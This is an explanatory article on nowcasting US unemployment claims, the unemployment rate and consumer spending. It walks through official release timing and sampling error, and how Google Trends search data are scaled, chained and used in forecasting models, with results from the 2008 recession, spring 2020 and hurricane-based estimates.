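# Nowcasting unemployment and consumer activity with machine learning and alternative data

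## What is being estimated, and when the official figures arrive

Nowcasting means estimating an economic figure for the present or the very recent past before the official figure is published. The term comes from meteorology, but economists can't look up today's unemployment rate the way a weather forecaster can look up today's temperature. Statistical agencies need time to collect and check answers from households and firms, so the latest official figure always describes the economy as it was some weeks earlier. Central banks, which set interest rates based on their assessment of the economy, developed many of the methods.

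A forecast covers a period that has not begun, and a backcast covers one that has ended but has no published figure yet. On 10 November 2026, an estimate of US consumer spending in December was a forecast, one for November was a nowcast, and one for October was, strictly, a backcast. Economists often call the October estimate a nowcast too because, as with the November one, the official figure is missing and faster data exist.

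### The targets and their calendar

Four US figures are the usual targets. In an ordinary month they arrive like this:

| Figure | What it measures | Period it covers | Usual publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claims | New applications for unemployment insurance | A week ending on Saturday | The following Thursday |
| Unemployment rate | Share of the labour force without a job and looking for one | One week a month, usually the one containing the 12th | Three to four weeks later |
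| Retail sales | Receipts of shops, online sellers and restaurants | A calendar month | Around the middle of the next month |
| Personal consumption expenditures (PCE) | Household spending on goods and services of all kinds | A calendar month | About four weeks after the month ends |

Initial claims are published the soonest of these figures. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2025) defines an initial claim as a request, filed by an unemployed person after a separation from an employer, for the state to determine basic eligibility for benefits. The figure counts applications, so it includes some people who turn out not to qualify. It comes out five days after the week ends, which leaves little time for a nowcast of claims to be useful. Claims matter at least as much as an input to other nowcasts, because they are among the best early signs of where the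 unemployment rate is going.

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* defines people as unemployed if they had no work during the reference week, were available for work, and had actively looked for it in the four weeks ending with that week. People on layoff who expect to be recalled count as unemployed even if they haven't looked for work. Receiving unemployment benefits is not a criterion, so a graduate looking for a first job counts as unemployed without having filed a claim. Benefit claims are therefore only a partial guide to the unemployment rate.

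Under this definition, the rate can also fall when nobody has found work. In November 2026 it dropped from 4.1% to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the drop to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000. A nowcasting model that uses only data on layoffs and hiring will miss such a change.

The timing of the unemployment rate explains much of the demand for nowcasts. According to the Census Bureau, which does the fieldwork, interviewers go out in the week that includes the 19th and ask about the week before, known as the reference week. *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual wait for the result at three to four weeks from the reference week. The report typically appears on the first Friday of the month (Atlanta Fed, *Labor Report First Look*, 2026),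 so the rate published on 4 December 2026 described 8 to 14 November. If a large firm dismisses its staff on the Monday after a reference week, the dismissals can show up in initial claims ten days later. They cannot show up in the unemployment rate until the next month's survey is published, seven or eight weeks after they happened.

Retail sales and PCE both measure consumer spending. The Census Bureau compiles retail sales from a survey of retailers. The figure is not adjusted for inflation, so it can rise because people bought more or because prices went up. It excludes most services apart from restaurants. PCE, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, is broader and includes rent, health care and travel. It also includes an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes, although no such payment takes place. Any private payment series will therefore be closer to retail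 sales than to PCE. Retail sales are also one of the inputs to PCE.

Other countries have different release schedules. Eurostat publishes the euro area's monthly unemployment rate about a month after the month ends. The UK's Office for National Statistics publishes a three-month average about six weeks after the last month ends.

### How firm the official figures are

Like a nowcast, the official unemployment rate is an estimate. It comes from a survey of 60,000 households, and a different 60,000 would have given a slightly different rate. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. For the one-month change in the rate in January 2026, Brave and colleagues cite a 90% interval of roughly 0.22 percentage points either way. The published rate fell to 4.3% that month, and the St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* gives the unrounded fall as 0.09 points, which is small enough to be due to sampling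 error alone.

January was typical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* works through a similar case, in which unemployment rose from 4.3% in August 2025 to 4.4% in September. The unrounded rise was 0.12 points, but a change needed to reach 0.21 points to be statistically significant. Between January 2024 and March 2026, only two monthly changes were significant, in February and July 2024. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends watching three months at a time, because a cumulative change of 0.3 points or more is much stronger evidence of a real shift.

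The interval widens when unemployment is higher and when fewer households answer the survey. At an unemployment rate of around 6%, the Bureau's technical note gives an interval of about 0.3 percentage points either way. The St. Louis Fed measured the effect of falling response by comparing February 2022 with June 2025, two months with similar unemployment and identical labour force participation. The response rate had fallen from 73.7% to 67.4%, and the change needed for statistical significance had risen from 0.18 to 0.21 points. This loss of precision is modest, and the survey remains far better than anything that could replace it.

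Sampling error also limits how accurately any nowcast can predict the published rate. The Bureau's 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate (*Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*), where the standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For the monthly change, an interval of 0.22 points to each side therefore implies a standard error of about 0.13 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone who knew the true change in unemployment exactly and added it to last month's published rate would still miss the new published rate by about 0.11 points on average. In calm times, then, a good part of what a nowcast has to predict is sampling error.

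Official figures also change after publication. The department first counts initial claims by the state that must pay the benefit, and a week later replaces that advance figure with a count by the claimant's state of residence. These corrections tend to be small. The total for the week ending 22 November 2025 went from 216,000 to 218,000. Payroll employment, a count of jobs from a separate survey of employers that appears in the same report as the unemployment rate, is revised much more. The Bureau revises each month's payroll figure twice to include late survey responses, then once a year adjusts the whole series to a nearly complete count from tax records, as its *Monthly Employment Situation Report*: Quick Guide describes. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that revisions had removed 78,000 jobs from September and October together. The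 unemployment rate is revised less, and the Bureau leaves earlier months alone until the end of the year, when it may revise the last five years of seasonally adjusted figures.

Revisions can mislead anyone testing a nowcasting model on old data. The series on a statistics website today is the latest vintage, meaning the current version of the data, and may differ from what a forecaster could have seen at the time. Using it unknowingly is one form of look-ahead bias, an error in which the model receives information from after the forecast date.

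Seasonal adjustment accounts for some of those revisions. Shops hire before Christmas, schools let staff go in summer, and building sites slow down in winter, and these swings are large enough to hide other changes. Statisticians estimate the usual swing for each week or month from past years and remove it. The claims release of December 2025 gives an example. In the week ending 29 November, which contained Thanksgiving, states received 197,221 claims, 49,419 fewer than the week before. The department's seasonal factors implied a fall of only 21,172. Since raw claims fell by more than that, the adjusted figure also fell, by 27,000 to 191,000. Dividing the raw counts by the adjusted ones gives factors of about 1.13 for the week before Thanksgiving and 1.03 for Thanksgiving week, which means claims normally run about 13% and 3% above trend in those weeks.

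The adjusted figure of 191,000 was the lowest in over three years. One year later, the Thanksgiving-week figure was 181,000, the lowest since 1969. In ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026), Thomas Simons, an economist at the financial firm Jefferies, called the number "difficult to trust" because of adjustment noise around the holiday. Multi-year lows in two consecutive Thanksgiving weeks may reflect the seasonal factors as well as the labour market. Some researchers avoid this problem by predicting unadjusted claims, as Lee, Tonneau and colleagues did in *Supplementary Information for Can Social Media Reliably Estimate Unemployment?*, a study of Twitter posts as a predictor of claims. Private data also need seasonal adjustment, and a series that began in 2021 has only a handful of Decembers from which to estimate a normal one.

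### Faster data, and what they leave out

Alternative data are data that someone, usually a private firm, collected for another purpose and that researchers reuse to measure the economy. Google records searches to run its search engine, the job site Indeed holds job adverts because employers pay to place them, and the payroll company ADP has records of who is on a payroll because it processes the pay. Most of these data exist within days, and some within hours, because they don't require survey interviews.

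These data do not come from a sample drawn to represent the country. The Current Population Survey selects addresses at random from a list, with a known probability for each. An address with a one-in-2,000 chance of selection stands for 2,000 addresses, and statisticians then correct for households that do not answer and match the totals to the known population. A job site has no such list. Its adverts are a convenience sample, meaning they come from whichever employers chose to use the site.

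Adding more users of the same kind does not correct this error. Suppose an app has ten million users in the labour force, of whom 3% are unemployed when the national rate is 4%. The app's figure has a sampling error of less than a hundredth of a point, but it is still wrong by a full point. Brave and colleagues, who build a labour market nowcast at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describe the choice as a trade-off between speed and coverage, because alternative data arrive earlier than official statistics but cover only some people instead of everyone.

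How much the missing coverage matters depends on whether the gap it creates stays constant. If the rate among the app's users is always one point below the national rate, a researcher can add the point back and have a good early estimate. Adjusting a fast private series to agree with a slower official one is called benchmarking. It fails when the gap changes, for instance because the app becomes popular with students. Researchers cannot detect such a change from the private series alone and must wait weeks for the official figure. The Chicago researchers therefore regard alternative data as a complement to official statistics, not a substitute.

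In a crisis, speed matters more than coverage. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, conditions changed too fast for a survey of one week a month to keep up, and Brave and colleagues judge that alternative data proved invaluable then. When a government shutdown left October 2025 without an unemployment rate, the survey's coverage was not available even with a delay.

### Yardsticks for a nowcast

Researchers compare their nowcasting models with benchmarks. The simplest is the no-change forecast, also called a random-walk forecast, which predicts that the next figure will equal the last one. It is surprisingly hard to beat for the unemployment rate, because the rate hardly moves in most months. A nowcast within 0.1 percentage points of the published rate may therefore be no more accurate than a no-change forecast.

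An autoregressive benchmark uses more of the past. It predicts a series from its own earlier values and nothing else:

$$\hat{y}_t = c + a_1 y_{t-1} + a_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + a_p y_{t-p}$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction for period $t$, the $y$ values on the right are earlier figures, and the researcher estimates the constant $c$ and the weights $a_1$ to $a_p$ from past data. Setting $c$ to zero, $a_1$ to one and the other weights to zero gives back the no-change forecast. If a model with Google searches in it cannot beat this equation, the searches have added nothing that the official series did not already contain.

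The consensus forecast is the average or median of professional forecasters' predictions. For initial claims, Lee and colleagues used the median from a Bloomberg survey of around 50 economists, taken on the Friday before the release. Professionals read the news, the claims figures and often the alternative data too, so beating them is a harder test than beating a statistical model. No such survey exists for single states or cities, so Lee and colleagues used an autoregressive model as the benchmark there.

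The consensus forecast and the no-change forecast can agree in an ordinary month. Before the November 2026 report, forecasters surveyed by the data firm FactSet expected unemployment to stay at 4.1%. The published figure was 4.0%, so both benchmarks missed by 0.1 points. A model that predicted 4.0% would have beaten them, but the change was smaller than the margin of error of the official unemployment survey. One such month proves very little about a model's accuracy, so researchers compare forecasts over years.

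Two measures summarise the errors over a whole test. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2}$$

Here $e_t$ is the error in month $t$ and $n$ is the number of months. A model that misses by 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 points in three successive months has an MAE of 1.2 divided by 3, or 0.40. Its squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 1.00, which average 0.34, so its RMSE is the square root of 0.34, or 0.58. A second model that misses by 0.4 points every month has the same MAE, but its RMSE is only 0.40. The first model's RMSE is higher because squaring gives more weight to its single large miss, which accounts for 98% of its total squared error.

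An RMSE far above the MAE is a sign that a few months with large errors dominate the RMSE. In the test by Brave and colleagues, which covered January 2018 to March 2026, the no-change forecast of the unemployment rate had an MAE of 0.30 points and an RMSE of 1.13, while the Bloomberg consensus had an MAE of 0.23 and an RMSE of 0.72. Both RMSEs are large mainly because of the errors in spring 2020, so neither reflects the error in a normal month.

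The unemployment rate supplies twelve observations a year, while Google can supply thousands of search terms, so some of those terms will have moved with unemployment by chance. A model that relies on them overfits, meaning that it reproduces quirks of the past data and then predicts badly. To guard against this, researchers use out-of-sample testing, in which they calculate error measures and compare the model with benchmarks only on periods they did not use to build it. To predict claims at the start of 2020, for example, Lee and colleagues fitted their models to data from 2016 through 2018, used 2019 to choose settings such as how many past weeks to include, and then moved the window forward week by week to the end of 2022.

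## Google searches as a signal of job loss

People who lose their jobs often search Google for phrases such as "unemployment office" or "file for unemployment" before they apply for benefits. Google Trends, a free website, shows how popular a search term has been since January 2004. Its data appear within about two days, sooner than any of the official figures. Economists have used these data to nowcast unemployment since 2009, but the raw downloads are noisy and awkwardly scaled, and they usually need correcting before they can go into a model.

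### How Google makes a Trends series

Google Trends does not show how many times people searched for a term. It shows the term's share of all searches in a given place, scaled so that the highest share in the requested period equals 100:

$$I_t = 100 \times \frac{K_t / G_t}{\max_s \,(K_s / G_s)}$$

Here $K_t$ is the number of searches for the term in period $t$, $G_t$ is the total number of searches in that period, and the denominator is the largest share in any period $s$ covered by the request. Google rounds the result to a whole number.

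The Google index measures a term's share of all searches, so it can fall even when people look for work as much as before. D'Amuri and Marcucci (2012) found in *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment* that the index for "jobs" dips at the end of every year because Christmas searches inflate the total. Researchers remove such swings with seasonal adjustment, but the seasonal pattern in searches is quite different from the one in official labour statistics.

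The scaling causes a separate problem, because a new peak changes all the earlier values. Hal Varian, Google's longtime chief economist, gives an example in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?* (2017). If the underlying values are 1,000 and 2,000, the index shows 50 and 100. If the next value is 3,000, a fresh download shows 33, 67 and 100. The ratios stay the same apart from rounding, but after a very large spike, rounding can hide substantial changes. If searches at the peak are twenty times their normal level, a normal week scores 5 and the next possible score is 6, so the index cannot show changes much smaller than 20%.

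Google also calculates the index from a random sample of searches. Borup, Rapach and Schütte (2021), in *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data*, put the sample at about 1% and note that it changes with the time of the request and the requester's IP address. Two people who request the same series on different days will therefore get somewhat different numbers.

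The random error in a sample of Google searches depends on how many relevant searches the sample contains. *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches* (Tuhkuri, 2016) used a set of 13 terms about unemployment benefits that Americans searched for about 270,000 times a month. A simple random sample of 1% would contain about 2,700 of those searches. The typical random error in a count is roughly its square root, which here is 52, or about 2% of the monthly figure. A single day's sample would contain about 90 searches, with an error of more than 10%. In a state with a hundredth of the country's searches, the sample would contain about one such search a day, so the daily series would be almost pure noise.

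Some of Google's other adjustments also matter most for rare terms. According to Google's help page, Trends shows terms with very low volume as 0 and adds small random fluctuations to every series to protect users' privacy. It also excludes repeated searches by the same person over a short time and searches that Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews run internally.

### Building a long daily history

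Google Trends provides daily data only in blocks, so anyone who wants ten years of daily figures has to assemble them from many requests. Each block has its own peak of 100, which means that a score of 60 in one block and a score of 60 in the next can stand for very different shares. Borup and colleagues, who needed daily data from 2005 to 2020 to predict initial claims, put the blocks on a common scale like this:

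1. They requested each seven-month block ten times and averaged the ten versions.
2. They made each block overlap the previous one by a month.
3. For the month in common, they calculated the average daily value in both blocks and divided the newer average by the older one.
4. They multiplied all the earlier data by that ratio, then did the same at the next overlap.

Averaging deals with the sampling error. If ten downloads are independent, the random error shrinks by the square root of ten, or about two thirds, so an error of 10% in a daily figure becomes one of about 3%. The ratio deals with the scale. Borup and colleagues illustrate it with two very short blocks that overlap in one period:

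| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 90 | 99 | |
| Second block | | 85 | 76 |
| Chained series | 77.27 | 85 | 76 |

Period 2 scores 99 in the first block and 85 in the second, although the searches were the same. One unit on the first scale is therefore worth 85/99, or about 0.859, units on the second. Multiplying period 1's score of 90 by this ratio gives 77.27. The chained series keeps the 10% rise from period 1 to period 2 and the 11% fall from period 2 to period 3. Joining the blocks without rescaling would show a fall from 99 to 76, or 23%, more than half of it due to the change of scale.

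Chaining a series from 2005 to 2020 with a new block every six months takes about 30 links, and an error in any one ratio shifts all the values before it. This is another reason to average several downloads first. Borup and colleagues also redid the seasonal adjustment at every forecast date, using only the data available by then, because an adjustment based on the whole series would have caused look-ahead bias.

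The Google Trends API, which Google (2025) announced as an alpha test on 24 July 2025, would make the chaining unnecessary. Its values stay on the same scale across requests, so a researcher can add the latest days to an old series without downloading everything again. It offers daily, weekly, monthly and yearly figures up to two days before the request.

Two restrictions make the API less useful for nowcasting. Its data go back only 1,800 days, or about five years. In December 2026 that window starts around the beginning of 2022, so it excludes the 2008 financial crisis and the layoffs of spring 2020, the periods in which searches have helped forecasters most. Access is also limited. In August 2026 Google was still accepting applications from a restricted set of testers, and Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026), who were building a large archive of trending searches, reported in *GoogleTrendArchive*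 that they had no access.

### How much repeated downloads differ

Varian wrote his 2017 article in reply to Simon van Norden, who had complained that Trends data are not replicable because the historical values keep changing. The dispute concerned the series Varian had used to predict initial claims. He compared the 2011 data with a new download and found that one was approximately a stretched and shifted version of the other, with the same seasonal pattern and the same jump at the start of the recession. He advised researchers to save the data used for each estimate, as they should with official figures that agencies later revise.

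This result was reassuring, but it covered a favourable case, a broad category of searches across the whole United States. *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data* generated artificial series using Google's method and found that sampling error can be a serious problem for relatively unpopular terms. Averaging several downloads only partly solved this.

The largest test on published research is much less reassuring. *When Samples Shape Significance* (Ale, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reran the analyses in 24 papers from leading economics journals that used Google Trends. It repeated each analysis with the same series downloaded on 40 different days, changing nothing else. The new t-statistics, which measure how large an estimate is relative to its standard error, were 31% smaller on average. Only 55% of the new results were statistically significant, compared with 85% of the originals,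 and 9% had the opposite sign.

The new t-statistics were smaller than the published ones in 70% of cases. If the published results had been typical draws, sampling noise would have made only about half of the new t-statistics smaller. Selection is the likely reason, since researchers who happen to draw a sample with a strong result are more likely to publish it, and a second draw is then usually weaker. In just under half of the papers, the results stayed significant in all 40 versions, and the papers with the noisiest series did worst.

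Most of these papers used searches to measure public attention or behaviour, so the 31% does not apply directly to models of unemployment, but the habit of relying on a single download does. Ale and colleagues found only two studies that had downloaded several samples of the same query, and both had averaged them. If a nowcasting study uses only one download, some of its accuracy may be due to the particular sample it drew.

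### Which searches to count

Researchers have to decide which searches indicate job loss. D'Amuri and Marcucci used the single word "jobs" because it was the most popular of the terms they considered and because job seekers of all kinds use it. Even when searches for "facebook" were at their peak, there was about one search containing "jobs" for every ten of them. They subtracted searches for "Steve Jobs", but could not subtract searches by people who already had a job and wanted a better one. Economists usually assume that employed people search more when the economy is strong, which would raise the index when unemployment is low.

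Tuhkuri used searches about unemployment benefits rather than searches for jobs, reasoning that a laid-off worker is likely to start there, while job searches can rise for many other reasons. Tuhkuri combined the 13 most searched of 125 candidate terms into one index, and about half of the searches were for "unemployment benefits". But people also search for benefits when the rules change. The index jumped in July 2010, when President Obama signed a law extending unemployment compensation, and again in January 2014, around the time the extension ended. Both jumps would tend to raise a model's estimate of unemployment.

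Borup and colleagues note that adding or removing a plural "s" can noticeably change how well a search term predicts employment. They began with 15 phrases, expanded them to 270 using Google's related searches, dropped the rare ones and used a machine-learning model to weight the remaining 103. The list includes terms specific to one state, which are useful when layoffs are concentrated there. Their tests started in 2015, so they built the list only from data up to the end of 2014. Picking terms that were popular in 2020 would have given the model information about the pandemic in advance.

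Google also groups related searches into topics, so a researcher can request the topic "unemployment" instead of a particular phrase. Aaronson, Brave and colleagues (2020) did this in *Using the Eye of the Storm to Predict the Wave of Covid-19*, a Chicago Fed study of benefit claims, to capture the many ways people might phrase the same question. A topic is less sensitive to wording and, because it covers more searches, less noisy. However, the researcher doesn't control which searches it includes, and a broad topic is likely to include more people who are only following the news.

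Letting an algorithm pick the terms carries a different risk, which is that it may pick some with no clear link to the outcome. *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (Choi and Varian, 2011) used an automatic method to find search categories that predicted consumer confidence in Australia. Two of the categories it chose concerned types of vehicle, which made some sense because demand for them follows the price of petrol. The other was "Crime & Justice", for which Choi and Varian had no explanation. They also said there was no way to know whether the correlation would last.

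D'Amuri and Marcucci tested how much a keyword's meaning matters by building forecasts from a search term that had nothing to do with looking for work. Of all such terms, they chose the one that had moved most closely with unemployment in the past. Its forecasts never ranked among the best on new data, which is good evidence that the searches for "jobs" contained real information about unemployment.

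### What searches add to a forecast

In an early study, *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits*, Google economists Varian and Choi (2009) predicted initial claims from past claims, then added data on related searches. The search data reduced the mean absolute error of one-week-ahead forecasts by 15.74% on weeks the model had not seen.

The gain did not hold up when Choi and Varian revised the model. On data up to July 2011, adding searches raised the mean absolute error from 3.37% to 3.68%, though it reduced the error from 3.98% to 3.44% during the recession of December 2007 to June 2009. They also examined four turning points, where claims stopped rising or stopped falling. The model with searches did better at all four, by 22% in spring 2009 but by less than 1% in July 2010. These gains are slightly overstated, because Choi and Varian could see from the completed series where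 the turning points were.

The pattern makes sense because the model without searches was nearly the same as a no-change forecast, with a weight of 0.98 on the previous week's figure. Such a forecast is very good when claims change little from week to week but poor when they change direction. Searches can help at those turning points, but in calm weeks they mostly add noise.

D'Amuri and Marcucci forecast the unemployment rate and reported larger gains. They compared more than 500 models over March 2007 to June 2011, using initial claims, searches for "jobs", both or neither. To match the official survey, they used searches from its reference week and the three weeks before it. The best model for predicting one month ahead combined claims with searches. Its mean squared error was 0.026, against 0.032 for the best model without searches fitted to the same years. The working paper's introduction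 gives a wider gap of 28%. The root mean squared errors are 0.16 and 0.18 percentage points, a difference of about 0.02 points.

The Google models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because Google's search data begin in 2004. They had only about three years of data to fit, while models based on claims could use forty. The best of the forty-year models had an error only 8% higher than the best Google model's, and the difference was not statistically significant. D'Amuri and Marcucci find it striking that the Google models did so well with so little data.

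Their best-known result is a comparison with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Forecasts based on searches had a mean squared error 67% lower than the professionals', which corresponds to an RMSE about 43% lower. The test somewhat favored the search-based forecasts, because the authors used the models that had performed best in their monthly comparison, whereas the professionals had to forecast without knowing which method would work.

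In the published version, D'Amuri and Marcucci (2017), *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment*, search-based models still outperform professional forecasters and are compared with more alternatives. At short horizons, models based on surveys of employers' expectations, which have a longer history, did better than search-based models. The search-based models did best at the start of the recession, and their advantage levelled off afterwards.

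The economists Nikos Askitas and Klaus Zimmermann were the first to forecast unemployment with Google data, in a 2009 study of Germany. The same year, D'Amuri's *Predicting unemployment in short samples with internet job search query data* reported that job searches improved forecasts of Italy's quarterly unemployment rates at nearly all horizons. In 2016, Tuhkuri listed studies covering 14 countries. All of them used data from around the 2008 crisis, so the literature had in effect tested the idea on one event, a steep rise in unemployment followed by a slow fall.

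Tuhkuri's own test covered January 2008 to October 2014, which includes much more of the recovery. The benchmark predicted the unemployment rate from the previous month and the same month a year earlier. Adding searches about benefits reduced the average error for the current month from 4.58% of the rate to 4.38%. At 8% unemployment, that is a drop from 0.37 to 0.35 percentage points. For the next month, the error fell from 7.57% to 7.01%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and adding the searches made forecasts for two to five months ahead worse.

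During the recession alone, the gains were about four times as large. The error fell by 18% for the current month and by 34.5% for the next month, and the second reduction was statistically significant. After the initial jump in unemployment, the model with searches predicted rates that were too low. Tuhkuri concluded that the benefit was modest, short-lived and confined to particular episodes.

Tuhkuri's results also show why a strong correlation is weak evidence that a variable predicts well. The search index had a correlation of 0.87 with the unemployment rate in the same month and 0.92 with the rate six months later, but both numbers mostly reflect one large rise and fall that the two series shared. In forecasts, the searches were reliably useful at most one month ahead.

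D'Amuri and Marcucci's evidence is more favourable to Google searches than Tuhkuri's, probably in part because the recession dominated their test period. When they repeated their comparison of models from July 2009, after the recession had ended, the best models still included searches, but that test covered only two years. The two studies also used different keywords, so comparing their results can't settle which keywords are better.

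### Spring 2020

The pandemic gave researchers a second, much larger event to study. Initial unemployment claims rose from about 250,000 in the week ending 14 March 2020 to 2.9 million a week later. Larson and Sinclair (2020), in *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19*, compared several models over the ten weeks from mid-March to mid-May. Their test was pseudo-real-time, meaning that each forecast used only data available on the day. Each Thursday, when Google's data went up to Monday, they predicted the claims people would file by Saturday.

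One model used searches for "unemployment" in each state. Another, an autoregressive benchmark, used past claims. A third used the number of weeks since a state had declared a Covid-19 emergency, without searches or past claims. Washington declared first, on 29 February, and the last states followed on 16 March, so claims in the early states were a guide to later claims in the others.

| Week ending (2020) | Official claims, first release | State searches | National autoregressive benchmark | Emergency declarations |
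|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 2.90m | 0.26m | 0.25m | 0.30m |
| 28 March | 5.82m | 2.89m | 1.70m | 4.27m |
| 4 April | 6.20m | 9.24m | 4.62m | 6.47m |
| 18 April | 4.27m | 5.47m | 4.23m | 4.42m |
| 2 May | 2.85m | 3.30m | 3.03m | 3.08m |
| Mean absolute error, all ten weeks | | 1.18m | 0.93m | 0.67m |

All the models missed the first surge. In the week of 28 March, the search-based forecasts were much more accurate than the benchmark, though they still missed half of the claims. A week later they overestimated claims by three million, and from then on the benchmark was usually more accurate. Over the ten weeks, the forecasts based on state searches had a larger MAE than the national benchmark and nearly the same MAE as a benchmark fitted state by state, at 1.20 million. Forecasts based on emergency declarations were more accurate than all of these, which suggests that a well-chosen fact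 about a particular crisis can be a better predictor than a general measure of public interest.

Searches performed poorly partly because Larson and Sinclair estimated their state model on data starting in February 2020. On 19 March, when they forecast the first surge, these data covered only a few fairly calm weeks, which contained hardly any information about how many claims follow a huge rise in searches.

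### Learning from hurricanes

Aaronson and colleagues used earlier disasters to estimate the link between Google searches for "unemployment" and benefit claims. Some people search for the word because they have lost a job and want to claim benefits, while others have read about unemployment in the news, are worried about their own job or are curious. News coverage of a recession prompts many searches of the second kind, so a model estimated on ordinary data mixes the two and gets the link to claims wrong.

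A hurricane comes close to separating searches by people who have lost their jobs from searches prompted by bad economic news. It puts many people in one state out of work within days, and unemployment claims there can rise as much as twentyfold. Searches about unemployment in that state rise too, and because a storm caused the increase, most of the additional searches probably come from people who need to file a claim. The rest of the country provides the comparison, since national news and seasonal swings affect searches everywhere.

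The authors used the seven costliest hurricanes to reach the US mainland since 2004, from Katrina to Irma, and took the worst-hit state in each case. For every week from six months before landfall to six months after, they compared the state with the whole country:

$$\ln\left(\frac{C_{\text{state}}}{C_{\text{US}}}\right) = \alpha_h + \beta \,\ln\left(\frac{S_{\text{state}}}{S_{\text{US}}}\right) + \varepsilon$$

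Here $C$ is initial claims, $S$ is the search index, $\varepsilon$ is the error and $\alpha_h$ is a constant for each hurricane, included because Texas always has more claims than Louisiana. The main quantity of interest is the elasticity $\beta$, the percentage change in claims that accompanies a 1% change in searches.

The estimate of $\beta$ was 1.16 (standard error 0.20), which means that when searches in a state double relative to the rest of the country, its share of claims rises by a factor of about 2.2. Leaving out each hurricane in turn gave estimates between 0.98 and 1.24, so the result did not depend on any one storm. In a placebo test that assigned each hurricane to a state far from its path (Harvey, which hit Texas, was assigned to New Jersey), the elasticity was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

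Aaronson and colleagues then applied the hurricane elasticity to each state's rise in searches in March 2020 and added up the results. Private forecasts for the week of 21 March ranged from one million to four million claims. The table compares Aaronson and colleagues' forecasts with two alternatives they report. The first is a version of Choi and Varian's model estimated on data from 2014 to 2019. The second, by economists Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Aaron Sojourner, combined searches with early reports of claims from individual states.

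| Week ending (2020) | Hurricane model | Its 95% prediction interval | Choi and Varian's model | Searches plus early state reports | Official claims, first release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 2.9m | 1.0m to 4.6m | 0.27m | 3.8m | 2.9m |
| 28 March | 5.0m | 4.2m to 6.0m | 1.7m | 4.7m | 5.8m |

The exact match for 21 March was partly luck, given how wide the interval was. But the model estimated a more than tenfold increase when the largest weekly count on record was below one million, using no pandemic data except the searches. Choi and Varian's model used the same kind of search data but missed almost the whole surge, because its estimated link between searches and claims came from six calm years.

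The model did less well for individual states. About 80% of them fell inside its 95% intervals in each of the two weeks, so the intervals were too narrow. Its errors for California and several other states went in opposite directions in the two weeks, which suggests that some people searched in one week and filed in the next. When the authors allowed for this delay, the two weeks' effects added up to an elasticity of 1.43, somewhat higher than the original estimate. They also pointed to reports that state offices could not process all the applications, which would delay claims further. The published version, *Forecasting unemployment insurance claims in realtime with Google Trends* (Aaronson, Brave and colleagues, 2022), reports that the method forecast claims better in real time than other commonly used models.

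The pandemic could have changed the relationship, because millions of people filed for the first time in 2020, learned how the system works and may no longer need to look it up. The Chicago Fed's *Initial UI Claims and Google Trends in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2023) tested this with Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022. The same calculation gave an elasticity of about 1, well within the range of the earlier storms.

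That evidence comes from one storm in one state, and searches matched claims less closely at the national level. National claims rose more sharply than searches after October 2022, and the gap narrowed only gradually. The Chicago Fed economists suspected that some of the rise did not reflect job losses, and pointed to reports that fraudulent claims in Massachusetts had inflated the national total. Fraudsters who file in other people's names have little reason to search for the nearest unemployment office, so in this case searches may have been a better guide to layoffs than the official count.

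## Turning hundreds of series into one estimate

Most early search models used one search index or a few terms, and ordinary regression could estimate them. Models with hundreds of series face two problems. The predictors arrive daily while the target is weekly or monthly, and there can be more predictors than past observations of the target.

The claims model of Borup and colleagues has both problems. It uses 103 search terms, with a separate value for each of the latest seven days, and one earlier figure for initial claims, which makes 7 × 103 + 1 = 722 predictors. For their first test forecast, for the first week of January 2015, they had ten years of weekly claims, or 520 observations. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. With more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit past claims perfectly but give different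 forecasts for next week.

### Daily searches and a weekly target

The simplest way to match daily searches to weekly claims is to average the seven days. This gives last Sunday's searches the same weight as yesterday's, although yesterday's may contain more news. Economists have developed an alternative called mixed-data sampling, or MIDAS, which keeps the days separate. In its restricted form, a formula with a few parameters sets the weights for all the days, for instance so that they decline smoothly into the past. Borup and colleagues use the unrestricted form, which gives every term on every day its own coefficient:

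$$y_t = \alpha + \beta\, y_{t-1} + \sum_{d=1}^{7}\sum_{k=1}^{103}\gamma_{k,d}\; g_{k,d} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is claims in week $t$, $g_{k,d}$ is the search index for term $k$ on day $d$ of the latest seven, $\gamma_{k,d}$ is the coefficient for that term on that day, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error.

The unrestricted form is practical for a weekly target because each term needs only seven daily coefficients. For a monthly target such as the unemployment rate, 103 terms and 30 days would require 3,090 coefficients, and ten years of data would provide only 120 observations.

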